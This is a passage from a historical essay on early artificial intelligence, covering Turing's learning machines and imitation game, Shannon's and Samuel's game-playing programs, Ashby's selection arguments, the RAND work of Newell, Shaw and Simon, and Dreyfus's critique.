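In a lecture in London in February 1947, Turing replied that machines do follow instructions, but that a machine able to alter its own instructions could learn from experience. A 1949 book by Hartree quoted Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing pointed out that she had not written that it could do only this. Hartree allowed that later machines might learn, and in 1950 Turing agreed with him. He added that Babbage's engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learned.

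Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's surviving papers before November 1946, and concludes that Hartree's objection helped push him towards it. That is plausible, but Turing was already writing to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby about the subject within about two weeks of Hartree's letter, so he may have had the idea beforehand. Hartree thought computers were just calculators. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, he looked forward to uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing thought of biology and cognition.

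In the 1950 paper, Turing gave a practical reason for making machines learn. He guessed that playing the game well might take a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets. An experimenter could try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness.

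A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. Turing had taught a simple machine a few things this way, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Rewards and punishments convey very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing answered the objection that a machine's rules can't change by saying that fixed rules can govern changes to lesser ones, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

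### From chess to conversation

Chess had been Turing's favourite example since the war. In a 1948 report he thought learning a language would be more impressive, but worried that it depended too much on sense organs and movement, so he described an imitation test based on chess. According to Gonçalves, two critics in Manchester prompted his later switch to conversation.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi debated with Turing at a seminar on 27 October 1949. In Gonçalves's account, Polanyi dismissed chess because people can specify its rules. This is the weaker half of Gonçalves's case, because Polanyi's comment on chess comes from a book he published in 1958, and Gonçalves has to combine it with the seminar's rough minutes to make it a reply to Turing.

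The evidence about the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson is much better. In a lecture in June 1949, he said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing told The Times that a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. Turing's copy of the lecture survives, with pencil marks beside the demand for a sonnet and beside a passage on Descartes, who had proposed conversation as a way to tell people from machines. In the 1950 paper, Turing quotes Jefferson's demand and imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan.

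Turing didn't give up on chess, though. At the end of the paper he says he doesn't know whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English, and recommends trying both.

### Did Turing reduce intelligence to calculation?

There is a good case that Turing made thought look mechanical. He replaced a question about thinking with one about performance and attached a percentage to it. In a letter of about June 1951, printed in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), he called the difference between brains and machines "largely a quantitative matter". The American AI pioneers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon liked his "definition" of thinking because it avoided any appeal to consciousness. They also saw a weakness in it, since a machine might pass by looking up replies in a large enough dictionary.

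But the percentage measures how often a judge can tell two players apart, which is a poor measure of intelligence. A machine far cleverer than any person would have to hide its abilities to win, for example by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, so the game cannot measure intelligence above the human level. Turing also thought that intelligence depended partly on the observer. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) points out that his 1948 report ends with a section on intelligence as "an emotional concept". If two people watch the same machine, the one who has worked out its rules will be less inclined to call it intelligent.

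In 1950 Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour probably consists in "a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though only a slight one. By "computation" he meant carrying out orders that the programmer understands at every step. The child machine he proposed would still run on a digital computer and follow fixed rules at the lowest level, so he believed that computation in the broad sense could produce thought. He said much less about optimisation. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher", which requires neither a utility function nor a best answer.

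Gonçalves goes further, arguing that the game was a thought experiment and that a machine built specially to pass it would not qualify. The first claim has support from Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered the paper as "propaganda" and recalled Turing giggling as he read parts of it aloud. The second is harder to reconcile with the text. Turing said in 1951 that rigging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be cheating, but his 1950 paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes. Gonçalves also applies his rule inconsistently. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test, and in 2025 he wrote that language models could now pass it.

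Whichever reading is right, Turing didn't get his ideas from RAND. RAND existed by 1950, when he published the imitation game, so the dates alone don't rule out its influence. But the paper's main arguments go back to his own work of 1936 and to disputes with people in Cambridge and Manchester. Military work did play a part, since Gonçalves traces Turing's talk of "imitation" to his wartime codebreaking, but that was British work against Germany.

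The documented influence went from Britain to America. Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950 and cited his paper three years later. In 1955 Shannon, McCarthy and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer project, based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Gonçalves observes that this conjecture is closer to Turing's 1936 machine, which needs exact instructions, than to his child machine, which was supposed to learn without them.

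## How could a machine outplay the person who built it?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that, with perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but their proof doesn't show which. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) looked for a way to make a computer choose good moves anyway.

In principle a computer could play chess by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. But a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own assumptions give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

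He also imagined a game between two players with the "unlimited intellect" that game theory assumes. They would sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces, and then one of them would resign or offer a draw.

### Scoring a position

Human players can't see to the end either, so they judge positions by rules of thumb, for example that a rook is worth about five pawns. Shannon combined such rules into an evaluation function, a formula that gives any position a score:

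*f* = 200*k* + 9*q* + 5*r* + 3(*b* + *n*) + *p* − 0.5(*d* + *s* + *i*) + 0.1*m* + …

Each letter is White's total minus Black's. The letters *k*, *q*, *r*, *b*, *n* and *p* stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; *d*, *s* and *i* for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses; and *m* for legal moves. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, but also has one more doubled pawn and ten fewer legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, a slight advantage for White. The king's weight of 200 is so large that nothing can make up for checkmate. Shannon admitted that the 0.5 for pawn weaknesses and the 0.1 for legal moves were rough guesses.

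The computer looks ahead and assumes the opponent will always choose the reply with the lowest score. Suppose the computer has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

| Computer's move | Scores after the two replies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −2 | −2 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0 |

Minimax picks B, because max(min(3, −2), min(1, 0)) = max(−2, 0) = 0. A hopeful player would choose A for the chance of 3, and a player who expected random replies would rate the moves equally, since both average ½. Unlike the attacker in the bombing game, the computer does not need to randomise, because a chess opponent sees each move before replying. To look further ahead, it alternates maximum and minimum in the same way, working back from the last position to the first.

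The mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't think game-playing machines had much to do with game theory. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), he compared them to expert but limited human players, who rely on incomplete judgements of a position. He was right about the scores given to positions, which came from chess players. But the alternation of maximum and minimum came from game theory, and Shannon cited von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. The method passed from Princeton to Bell Laboratories without going through RAND. Shannon did have military uses in mind. His list of possible later machines included one for "strategic decisions in simplified military operations", along with others for translating languages and orchestrating melodies.

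### Searching every move or only some

Shannon called a search that follows every line to a fixed depth "type A". Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes even at a million a second. The machine would also play badly, because the search might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count White as a queen ahead just before Black recaptured.

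A "type B" search follows only promising lines, such as checks and captures, and scores only quiet positions. Shannon had evidence that people play this way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one experiment, the master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move.

Shannon preferred type B, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* records that most programmers did too until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms put type A ahead. Early programs of both types were weak. According to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), Turing worked through a selective program by hand in 1951, and it lost to a weak player. A later program at Los Alamos searched every move, but only on a six-by-six board, and it took 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side.

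Shannon still expected that a machine could beat its designer. He pointed out that anyone who writes a chess program can in principle work out every move it will make, and so in a sense can play equally well. In practice the calculation would take far too long. If both had the same time to think, the machine might well play better, since it would not be lazy or overconfident. But it would not learn from its mistakes. Shannon suggested a second program that would adjust the numbers in the evaluation function after each game, although he thought the available methods were not very practical.

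### Ashby's answer

Many people would not have accepted Shannon's answer, because they held that a machine can contain only what its maker put in, and that speed only lets it carry out its maker's ideas faster. Ross Ashby, the psychiatrist to whom Turing had written about machine learning, addressed this objection in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?"

The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, connects the question with the Argument from Design, which infers a divine designer from the order in nature. That argument assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker gave it. Ashby replied that a machine can also take in information from experience. After enough games, its design comes from both its maker and its environment.

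Ashby explained how this could work in his 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He treated intelligence as the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones, because producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that if someone read the random turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, they would find cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 spelled out more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air would spell out false equations just as readily, whereas a mathematician would reject them.

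A machine could therefore take its possibilities from a random source and keep whatever passed a test. The designer would have to supply the test, but would not need to know what would pass it. A small selection can set off a much larger one. For example, Ashby imagined choosing between the only two plumbers he knew, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The extra selectivity comes from the directory, which somebody had to compile beforehand.

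Ashby had built a simple machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It changed its own settings until four needles came to rest in the centre. He gave it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which ones would succeed.

The method's weakness is that random search can take a very long time. Ashby tried to illustrate this with a chess position in which each side has ten pieces and each piece has six moves. He calculated that finding the best next two moves, at a million possibilities a second, would take nearly a billion billion years, but he had multiplied the choices as if all ten pieces moved at once. A player moves one piece per turn and so has 60 choices. Two moves by each side therefore give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which would take about 13 seconds to search.

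Ashby's main remedy, solving a problem part by part, was sound. If a problem has 1,000 parts with 100 options each, testing every combination takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the parts are independent, each can be tested separately, and 100,000 trials are enough. At one trial a second, that takes little more than a day. Ashby thought many social and economic problems would divide up at least partly in this way, but he conceded that nobody had properly studied the question.

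### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a checkers program in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program used minimax, usually looking at least three moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) and further when captures were possible. Like Shannon's, its evaluation function was a weighted sum,

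score = *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + *c*₃*x*₃ + …,

where each *x* measures some feature of the board, such as how many squares a player can move to, and each *c* is its weight. Samuel handled the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, separately. He told the program that having more pieces was good, because with the opposite instruction it would have learned to give them all away.

Samuel's checkers program learned in two ways. In rote learning, it stored the positions it met, along with the scores it had found by looking ahead. If a later search three moves deep ended at a stored position, and that position's score also came from looking three moves ahead, the result was as good as searching six moves ahead. Samuel had to reduce each score slightly for every move it was carried back. Otherwise, when the program had a won game, many moves would lead to a win and the scores would not favor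 the ones that finished the game.

In what Samuel called generalisation learning, the program adjusted the weights in its scoring formula. After each search it had two scores for the current position, one directly from the formula and one carried back from several moves later. The second was usually more reliable, so the program changed the weights to bring the first closer to it. According to readers' notes on Samuel's paper, he tested the changes by having a version that kept learning play one with fixed weights. If the learner won, the fixed version took on its weights. If it didn't, the program altered the learner's weights at random and tried again. Good amateurs found the result "tricky but beatable".

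The experiment disproved the claim that a machine can never play better than its programmer, but the test was not very demanding, because Samuel was, as he wrote in his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), "not a very good checker player". People had also written the program's list of features. The program could set how much each one counted, but it had no effective way to generate new ones, and its learning soon levelled off. Eight years after the first paper, Samuel reported no progress on getting the program to generate features.

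Samuel had made progress on search, especially with a technique called alpha-beta pruning. In the example above, suppose the program examines move B first and finds that it guarantees 0. If it then finds the reply worth −2 to move A, it can reject A without looking at the other reply. Samuel calculated that a search ten moves deep, with eight choices per turn and moves examined in the ideal order, would examine about 66,000 positions and take five minutes. Without pruning, it would examine about a billion positions and take more than 1,000 hours.

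The program's reputation grew much faster than its ability. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM's newsletter called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a far stronger program, Chinook, analyzed the game in a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. He lost the game after an elementary blunder. Samuel's program then blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a rematch the next year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

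The program did worse against Walter Hellman, the world champion. Samuel wrote that in 1965 it lost four games to Hellman by mail and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer dates the match to 1966 and counts eight losses, four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

Even so, many people came to believe that computers had solved checkers. In 1965 Richard Bellman, the inventor of dynamic programming, thought it "safe to predict" a complete solution within ten years. Schaeffer and Lake were still working on one three decades later, when they wrote *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996). When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his checkers research, an official replied by asking if Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

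### Games as a measure of intelligence

A game has a winner, so it was natural to treat a win over a person as a win over human intelligence. Newspaper readers in 1962 could understand that a machine had beaten a master without knowing anything about weights or search. But they could learn little from the result about how the machine had won, or even how good it was at checkers. Samuel's program played the middle of the game surprisingly well but the opening and ending badly.

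Games also encouraged people to put minds and machines on a single scale. Ashby went furthest. He wrote that a workman whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower may control a thousand, and that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user "an I.Q of a million". The arithmetic is correct, but IQ doesn't work like horsepower. It measures how far a person is above or below average, and a score of a million would be meaningless in any existing population.

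Faster computers made programs stronger, but speed alone extended a full search of chess only slightly. Each further move by both sides multiplies the work by about 1,000, so a computer a million times faster can search only two moves further for each side. Samuel later doubted how much his checkers program had really learned. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit" in the method. Players below master level had found its weaknesses and could steer it into positions that it played very badly.

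Samuel chose checkers because it had known rules, a definite goal and at least one reliable sign of progress, the count of pieces. He warned in 1959 that many problems of economic importance don't even have known rules. Ashby, by contrast, thought chess might be a misleading test because he expected real problems to be easier to search. Moving a piece one square can completely change the value of a chess position, while in most natural systems a small change has a small effect.

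Ashby's argument covers the search for a solution but not the choice of test that the solution has to pass. For his social problem he suggested fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Somebody had to choose these conditions, and a society could meet all three and still be a terrible place to live. The rules of checkers define winning, but the answer from Dalkey's model of nuclear war depended on what he assumed governments valued, which a deeper search could not have determined.

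## What did Newell, Shaw and Simon build at RAND?

Allen Newell came to RAND after a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, where he had learned some game theory and found that he didn't want to be a pure mathematician. His first RAND reports tried to put the theory of organisations into axioms. Then he spent six weeks with the Munitions Board in Washington and saw how poorly the axioms described the way it worked. Herbert Simon, his collaborator for nearly twenty years, tells the story in the memoir *Allen Newell* (Simon, 1997).

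Newell next ran experiments in which four people did a task together by passing messages. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he recalled that his subjects one summer included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. They each worked out what the group ought to do, then did it. Newell learned very little about ordinary behaviour and decided he needed a task too complicated for clever people to solve in advance.

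### A copy of an air-defence centre

He found one at RAND's Systems Research Laboratory, which opened in 1951 to study how people and machines work together. According to *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, the first staff were Newell and three psychologists, John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman. In rented rooms in Santa Monica, they built a copy of the Air Defense Direction Center at Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar screens.

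A crew had to follow every flight on the screens, decide which aircraft were hostile and choose when to send up fighters. The first crew, 28 college students, worked from February to June 1952. The second came from the Air Force and spent eight hours a day at it for about five weeks, while the experimenters kept adding aircraft. Newell recalled that the designers of such centres thought one could handle about 15 planes. The crews learned what they could ignore and ended up handling far more. (He remembered an improvement of "orders of magnitude", but several-fold is closer to what the experiments found.)

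The crews knew the outside world only through their screens and telephones. Newell described them as "living in their little bubble". Keeping the bubble intact took a lot of work. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's conference abstract, describes psychologists struggling to keep their distance from an experiment in which they constantly had to intervene.

The Air Force liked the training so much that it paid RAND to provide it across the country. RAND also agreed to adapt and maintain the programs for SAGE, the computerised air-defence system that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was developing. Marzocco records that RAND's managers and trustees thought this conflicted with its main purpose, but no other contractor was available. The laboratory had started with fewer than six people, and by 1956 it was a division of at least 800. RAND later made it a separate company, the System Development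 Corporation.

### From radar blips to symbols

Newell's job was to produce the radar pictures. He and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw used an early IBM machine, the Card-Programmed Calculator, to work out where each aircraft would be and print a series of maps. The machine was doing arithmetic, but the marks it printed stood for aircraft. Simon writes that this showed all three men that a computer could handle symbols that were not numbers.

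A symbol here is any pattern that stands for something. A radar operator sees a blip, compares it with a list of flight plans, finds no match and reports an unknown aircraft. The blip, the list and the report are all symbols. A computer, like Turing's universal machine, could do the same job once someone had written the operator's procedure down as rules. Newell and Simon concluded from this that a program could serve as a theory of how a person thinks, and that they could test the theory by running the program.

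The laboratory already described organisations in similar terms. *The Systems Research Laboratory and Its Program* (Chapman, 1952), a memorandum that Newell helped to write, uses an "Information Processing Center" as its general model for research on organisations. Hounshell dates the memorandum to 7 January 1952. Simon, who met Newell early that year, was at RAND as an economics consultant to its decision theorists, but he had spent years studying how organisations make decisions and came to see what the laboratory was doing. He remembered that they found common ground within minutes.

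Newell finally turned from studying organisations to studying minds after hearing a talk by Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 1954. Simon's memoir dates the talk to September, but Newell told Norberg it was in mid-November. Selfridge described a program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Newell called it a conversion experience. He said he went straight to Shaw's office, repeated the whole lecture to him, and spent the weekend designing a similar system to model the people in the air-defence centre.

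### Edwards on the closed world

Several historians have used air defence to help explain how computers entered the study of the mind. The best-known account is Edwards's *The Closed World* (1996). His "closed world" is a picture of the planet as a single contained struggle that a central command can watch and control with computers. His examples range from the SAGE air-defence system to the "Star Wars" missile-defence plan of the 1980s. The book's first chapter opens in Thailand in 1968, where American technicians watched screens linked to sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

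Edwards argues that projects like these also made the computer a central metaphor in psychology, so that scientists came to treat human and artificial minds as two kinds of information machine. Newell's career fits this argument closely. He began by studying airmen at radar screens, and the man who converted him worked at the laboratory that was building SAGE.

But much of what Newell remembered had nothing to do with air defence. As an undergraduate at Stanford he took classes from the mathematician George Polya, who taught that one could study the process of discovery. Polya's subject was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that shortens a search but does not guarantee the best answer. Newell also knew about Ashby's work and Shannon's plans for computer chess, and Merrill Flood's group at RAND had built mechanical animals that wandered about a room. Edwards doesn't think this research came about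 simply because the military ordered it. The Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* quotes him as placing SAGE's origins with academic scientists and engineers, "not with military imperatives". Air defence gave Newell a problem, a machine and an income, but the idea of guided search came from elsewhere.

### The Logic Theorist

Early in 1955 Newell, still on RAND's payroll, moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon. They meant to write a chess program but switched to geometry and then to logic. By 15 December they had a design they could work through by hand. Simon had his family and some students act it out, each playing one part of the program. Shaw got it running on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in the summer of 1956.

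The program, called the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in *Principia Mathematica*, a work of 1910–13 in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked only on the most elementary part, where letters stand for whole statements. In this notation ¬*p* means "not *p*", *p* ∨ *q* means "*p* or *q*", and *p* ⊃ *q* means "if *p* then *q*". There are five axioms. Two of them are enough for a short example:

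- (*p* ∨ *p*) ⊃ *p*
- *q* ⊃ (*p* ∨ *q*)

The Logic Theorist stored each formula as a branching list of symbols, with the main connective at the top and its two sides below. In the first axiom, the main connective is ⊃, the left side is *p* ∨ *p* and the right side is *p*. The program could therefore compare one side of a formula with one side of another without any information about what the letters meant. No existing programming language made this easy, so Newell, Shaw and Simon invented their own, the first built around lists.

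The program had four ways of attacking a theorem:

- **Substitution.** Replace a letter in a known formula, everywhere it occurs, with another letter or expression.
- **Replacement.** Exchange a connective for its definition, since *p* ⊃ *q* is defined as ¬*p* ∨ *q*.
- **Detachment.** To prove *B*, find a known formula *A* ⊃ *B* and try to prove *A*.
- **Chaining.** To prove *A* ⊃ *C*, find a known formula *A* ⊃ *B* and try to prove *B* ⊃ *C*.

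Detachment and chaining work backwards from the goal, turning the theorem into a new problem that may be easier. Take *p* ⊃ *p*, theorem 2.08 in the book, and suppose that the program knows only the axioms. Substitution fails, because none of the axioms has this form. Detachment can suggest proving *p* by itself, which is hopeless, because *p* could be any statement, true or false. Chaining works:

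1. The goal is *p* ⊃ *p*, so look for a known formula with *p* on the left.
2. Put *p* for both letters in the second axiom, which gives *p* ⊃ (*p* ∨ *p*).
3. The new goal is (*p* ∨ *p*) ⊃ *p*.
4. That is the first axiom, so the proof is complete.

Most theorems need more steps, and the possibilities multiply with each one, as they do in chess. The Logic Theorist reduced the possibilities by checking whether two formulas looked alike before it tried to match them. It counted, for example, how many different letters each side contained and how many places they filled. This saves work but can miss a proof. The formula ((*p* ∨ *q*) ∨ (*p* ∨ *q*)) ⊃ (*p* ∨ *q*) is the first axiom with *p* ∨ *q* in place of *p*, yet the counts differ.

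History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and that its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the book's. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* adds that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper containing one of the program's proofs. It describes the theorem as one about isosceles triangles, which can't be right, because the program did no geometry. It also wrongly says that the program used brute force, when in fact it searched selectively. In *The Logic Theory Machine*, their 1956 RAND paper, Newell and Simon contrasted the program's heuristics with the "systematic algorithms" that computers ordinarily ran.

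Systematic algorithms are better for this kind of logic, though. You can test a formula by trying every combination of true and false for its letters, and even theorem 2.85, with three letters, has only eight combinations. Around 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported that his systematic programs had proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes of computing. The Logic Theorist was soon obsolete as a theorem prover, but Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) presents it as a way of learning how people solve difficult problems. A person proving a theorem doesn't use Wang's method and may well fail on some theorems, as the program did on 14 of 52.

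### The General Problem Solver

To learn how people solve problems, the team asked them to think aloud. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon went through the record of one person solving logic problems and found a pattern they called means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, remembers an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference, applies it, and compares again.

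The General Problem Solver, whose first version was finished by 1960, used this method on several kinds of problem. One of its exercises was to turn *R* ∧ (¬*P* ⊃ *Q*) into (*Q* ∨ *P*) ∧ *R*, where ∧ means "and".

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| *R* ∧ (¬*P* ⊃ *Q*) | *R* is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (¬*P* ⊃ *Q*) ∧ *R* | The bracket has ⊃ where the goal has ∨ | Rewrite ¬*P* ⊃ *Q* as *P* ∨ *Q* |
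| (*P* ∨ *Q*) ∧ *R* | *P* and *Q* are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (*Q* ∨ *P*) ∧ *R* | None | Stop |

If an operation won't work yet, making it work becomes a goal of its own. A parent who wants to get a child to school needs to reduce a distance, which calls for a car. If the car's battery is dead, the parent first has to find a new one. Simon admits that the program could get too deep into such subgoals, with no way for its upper levels to take back control.

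"General" in the program's name meant that the method was separate from the subject. Someone still had to describe each new subject to the program, list the operations and specify which differences each one reduced. The team found ways for the program to learn some of this, but it never formulated a problem from an unfamiliar situation on its own. Hounshell is right that the name shows how much the team thought they had captured. They believed they had a general account of human problem solving, although their evidence for its central mechanism had started with one person doing logic exercises.

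### Good enough instead of best

Newell described RAND in the early 1950s as "a hotbed of game theory", and he wasn't very excited by it. Simon had a more developed objection. Game theory and economics described someone who knows every option, foresees the results of each and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Simon thought no manager had ever done this, or could. His alternative, bounded rationality, describes how agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power choose. *Herbert Simon*, a chapter in an online book, calls it "squarely opposed" to the classical economists' picture of omniscient choice.

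Simon's chooser sets a score *k* that would be good enough and takes the first action *a* it finds whose score *U*(*a*) is at least *k*, whereas an optimiser looks for the action with the highest score. If the search goes badly, the chooser lowers *k*. For example, a seller who wants at least £90,000 for a house and gets offers of £80,000 and then £95,000 accepts the second, without learning whether a third buyer would have paid £110,000.

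An economist can answer that this is optimisation after all, if we count the cost of searching. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and waiting for another one costs 2. If the seller refuses anything below *R*, the expected gain from one more offer is (100 − *R*)²/200. Setting this equal to 2 gives *R* = 80, so the best policy is to accept the first offer of 80 or more. This looks just like Simon's rule, but the economist's seller had to know the range of offers, their probabilities and the cost of waiting to work out the 80, while Simon's seller needed only a rough idea of a decent price. The two theories can predict the same sale, but they disagree about how the seller reached the decision, which is what Simon cared about.

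Simon wrote the first draft of "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), his best-known paper on the limits of rationality, as a consultant to RAND. In a note to the paper, he credited discussions in the summer of 1952 with four people, including Norman Dalkey, the RAND researcher who later defended game theory against its disappointed users. RAND therefore paid for both the theory of the optimiser and one of the main criticisms of it, and some of the same people worked on both. Newell applied the criticism in his 1955 design for a chess program, which would stop searching once it found a "good enough" move.

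This complicates O'Sullivan's picture of RAND as a place that fostered the idea of intelligence as pure calculation. Newell, Shaw and Simon did treat thought as computation in their programs, and they left out culture and politics, but they had rejected optimisation as a description of thinking. Bounded rationality also didn't imply that a mind could be without limits, because Simon's argument applies to anything with finite time and memory. A faster computer would search further than a person, but in chess and most other things it would still have to settle for a good enough answer.

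### Dreyfus's attack

In December 1965, five years after the General Problem Solver, RAND published "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which compared work like it to alchemy. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, wrote the paper after RAND took him on as a consultant in the summer of 1964 to assess AI research. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, where he had helped Bellman develop dynamic programming. Some of the staff objected to the paper. After a delay, RAND issued it in a series reserved for papers that gave their authors' own views.

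Dreyfus looked at game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition, and thought he saw the same history in each. An early program did something impressive on an easy case, its makers announced that they were on course for the larger goal, and then progress slowed. He used Simon and Newell's predictions as examples of these announcements, and wrote that by the same standard the first man to climb a tree could claim to be making progress towards the moon.

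Dreyfus had two main reasons for expecting the trouble to last, and the first was context. People work out what a sentence means, or which facts matter, from the whole situation they are in. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given a well-known example, "The box was in the pen". A reader knows at once that the pen is a child's playpen, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. To capture this in rules, a programmer would need facts about the sizes of boxes and pens, and then more rules to say when those facts are relevant. Dreyfus thought the programmer would always need more facts and rules. The General Problem Solver had avoided this difficulty because people had already picked out the essential information and given it nothing else.

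Dreyfus also argued that skilled people don't follow rules that they could state. A chess master first notices a weak square from a vague awareness of the whole board and then counts through moves from there, rather than counting through hundreds of moves to find it. Newell and Simon could reply that the master follows rules unconsciously, but Dreyfus said that they had assumed this without showing it. A rule can describe what a person does without the person following it, just as equations can describe a planet's orbit without the planet solving them.

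AI researchers were furious, and their replies varied in quality. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long memo in 1968, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised. Others enjoyed Dreyfus's defeat by a chess program. He had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one written by Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer. The loss embarrassed him but didn't refute his argument, which was about the programs of 1965 and the way people play.

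Simon gave a much better answer in 1973, based on experiments with the psychologist William Chase. They showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. A master did far better than a beginner with positions from real games, but hardly better when the pieces were placed at random. Simon concluded that masters store familiar patterns in memory, probably tens of thousands of them, and that recognising them is what Dreyfus called awareness of the whole board. This explains how a good move can stand out before any counting. The answer was also a partial concession to Dreyfus, because the patterns come from years of play and nobody had written them down as rules.

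Neither side won the argument about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining 200 million possible moves a second, according to Distillations. Dreyfus was right that masters do not play this way, but the computer did not need to play like them to win.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 would have surprised both camps. They learn from enormous quantities of text by adjusting billions of numbers, and they handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily although no programmer gives them facts about boxes and pens. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not capture context, but wrong if he meant that a digital computer could never deal with it. He later took neural networks more seriously than the General Problem Solver, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Newell and Simon were right to bet on computation but overestimated how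 much of it people could write by hand. Their idea of search has lasted better. Developers now train models to work through hard problems in steps, and some of the resulting text somewhat resembles the transcripts of people thinking aloud that Newell and Simon collected in 1957.

Simon used those transcripts to test his theory of thinking. He could compare a person's words with the General Problem Solver's output line by line and see where the theory had failed. Newer systems mostly don't serve this purpose. A language model can solve far harder problems, but the steps it writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer.

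## What did Turing and von Neumann say about machines overtaking people?

Before Newell and Simon set out to write programs that solved problems the way people do, Turing had already thought about machines that would do it better. Near the end of his 1950 paper on the imitation game, he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He knew that many readers would hope otherwise, and he listed the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should trust that they can't exist. He suspected that intellectuals felt this most strongly, because they value thinking most. He offered them consolation instead of an argument, suggesting they might find it in the transmigration of souls.

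### Minds above and below critical size

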